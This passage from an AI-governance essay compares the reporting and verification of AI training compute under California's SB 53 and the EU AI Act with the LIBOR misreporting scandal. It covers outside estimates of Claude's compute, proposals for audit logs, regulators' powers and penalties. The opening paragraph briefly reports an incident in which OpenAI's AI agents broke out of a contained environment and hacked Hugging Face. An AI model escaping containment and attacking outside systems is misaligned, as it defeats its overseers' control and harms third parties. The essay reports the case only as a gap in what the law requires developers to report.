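Definitions also determine what developers must report once the law covers them. After OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Checking a developer's honesty would not have helped in this case, because the law did not require a report.

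### When outsiders guessed too high

Developers seldom say how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it from whatever they can see. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He said these included some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

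Vladimir_Nesov, a forum user who had published such an estimate, explained what he thought had gone wrong in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of its Opus 4 series. He now thought the models were smaller than he had assumed and trained on less text for their size. Putting his old and new guesses into the first formula shows how much these changes affect the estimate.

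| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The result falls by a factor of four, although the model shrinks by less than a third. If an estimator works out the amount of text from the model's size, the size enters the formula twice, so any error in the size is squared.

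He also suspected that he had assumed the wrong number format. Chips run faster when they use less precise arithmetic, about twice as fast on older chips and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can still misestimate the training compute by a factor of two or more.

An earlier correction came in February 2025, when Anthropic told a writer who had just published a piece about its models that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The exchange appears on Willison's blog. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but according to Kaplan, most of the models it released in 2026 were still below 10²⁶.

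For the spring of 2008, the Wall Street Journal's LIBOR estimate was probably too high and Bonaldi's was probably too low. The known errors about Claude were all in the same direction, but the method doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

In 2008, banks reported lower borrowing costs than outsiders had calculated, and the banks turned out to be understating them. Anthropic's figures for training compute were also lower than outsiders had calculated, but the outsiders' mistakes are the more likely explanation, because they had to guess the size of the model, the amount of text and the number format, all of which Anthropic knew. In both cases, the size of the gap can't show whether the figures were underreported, and outsiders would need the records to find out.

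Spending is a poor substitute for them. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The invented training run above used 60 million chip-hours, which would cost $120 million at an assumed $2 an hour, or a little over 1% of that quarter's spending. The company's total spending also covers serving customers, running experiments and training other models, so it cannot show whether any one model is above or below 10²⁶.

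Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But according to Kaplan's figures, most of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms, so a developer that had simply become more efficient would look suspicious too. The check could still help a regulator decide where to look first, as the statistical tests of LIBOR could.

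### How the two figures compare

| | LIBOR submission before 2012 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The cost of a loan the bank might never take | Operations the developer has carried out |
| Who has the facts | The bank, and the lender if there was a loan | The developer, and often a cloud company |
| Room for judgement | A range of rates that nobody defined | What to include, and how to estimate it |
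| Reason to shade it | Trading profits and reputation | Legal duties above a threshold, and reputation |
| What outsiders see | Every bank's figure, every day | Proxies, and occasionally a figure |
| How often it arises | Every business day, for up to 150 rates | Once per model, with later updates |

The first row matters most. A developer cannot train a large model without producing evidence of the compute used. If each chip in the invented run drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would have used 84 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It would also have left invoices, and logs showing which chips worked on which job. A regulator with access to these records could reconstruct the total compute months later. By contrast, when a panel bank submitted a rate for a loan it never took, no record could show what that loan would have cost.

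Developers could also keep it in a form that is easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its computing work in a database for auditors to examine, including the chip-hours each job used and the model involved. They think the basic version would not withstand a determined attempt to mislead the auditors, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. They want to measure how a whole company divides its compute, but the same log would also help measure how much went into one model.

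A compute figure resembles a LIBOR submission only when the developer reports it before training. Erben and colleagues think a developer can usually be sure one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. A notice sent then is a forecast, and it may prove wrong if the developer changes the plan or the chips run more slowly than expected. Once the training has taken place, the developer can replace the forecast with a count, whereas a bank that never took the loan had no actual rate to replace its estimate with.

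The incentives to misreport are similar in kind but apply in different circumstances. A trader could profit from any movement in LIBOR, however small, on any day when contracts reset. A developer's legal duties change only at the compute threshold, so changing the reported figure by 10% brings no legal benefit if the model is far above or below it. Close to the threshold, the developer has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates. Concern for reputation can favor either a high figure, to suggest ample resources, or a low one, to suggest efficiency. This reasoning is based on how the rules work and is not evidence that any developer has misreported.

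A panel bank's submission was also only one of several used to set LIBOR, and the trimmed mean could exclude it. A developer's compute figure isn't averaged with anyone else's, so if it is wrong, the regulator bases its decision about that developer on a figure that contains the full error.

Outsiders have less published data for checking AI training compute than they had for LIBOR. The Journal could compare sixteen banks in 2008 because the BBA had published all their submissions. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. A journalist may therefore have no published figures to check for the other developers.

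### Who could check, and what a false figure would cost

Regulators may not be able to get this evidence. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU Act gives authorities the power to demand data from cloud companies, which may resist to protect their clients' secrets. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's law already forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. The Barclays submitters who objected in writing in 2007 and 2008 had no outside body they could count on to act.

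The Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. LIBOR also relied on companies to set their own practices and report on themselves, but British regulators did not take on the job of checking them until 2013.

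California may soon go further. Proposals in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They do not mention compute counts, but a verifier with access to a training run could check the count with little extra work.

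Some checking may happen voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would monitor measures that include how the company allocates compute. This would be a considerable improvement on LIBOR, where Barclays did not spot-check its submissions against its own loans until 2010, but it would still depend on Anthropic's continued consent.

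American penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the rate reported by You, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure in less than 15 minutes. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU maximum is closer to the LIBOR settlements, which began with Barclays's $453 million.

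Proving that a compute figure was false should usually be easier than proving that a LIBOR submission was. British prosecutors had to show what a submitter believed, because there was often no loan to compare with the submitted rate. An investigator can compare a compute figure with the training logs. Investigators and developers would still argue over which operations to include, and a developer that had applied a vague definition in good faith would have a reasonable defence.

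### An accurate count can still mislead

California's definition of a frontier model excludes any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, arguing that the lower one would catch too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their proposed threshold would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models, but they had foreseen the cause, writing that more efficient methods might require a lower threshold to catch the same capabilities.

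The same trend worries people who hope to use compute to verify international agreements. The forum user backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for most such proposals, because they suggest that a country or company could build a powerful model with less hardware than the proposals assume. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He also noted that Kaplan had said "most", and that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

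After 2012, LIBOR's administrators kept improving their checks while the lending it was supposed to measure dried up. AI training compute is comparable in that, although there is plenty of computing to measure, a correct total is now a weaker guide to what a model can do.

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that AI companies set common limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss reflects what a model can do more closely than compute does, but it leaves out everything the model learns during reinforcement learning. It would also be harder for outsiders to check. An electricity bill can help confirm how many operations a developer carried out, but to confirm a loss figure, an outsider would need the unfinished model and an agreed set of text to test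 it on.
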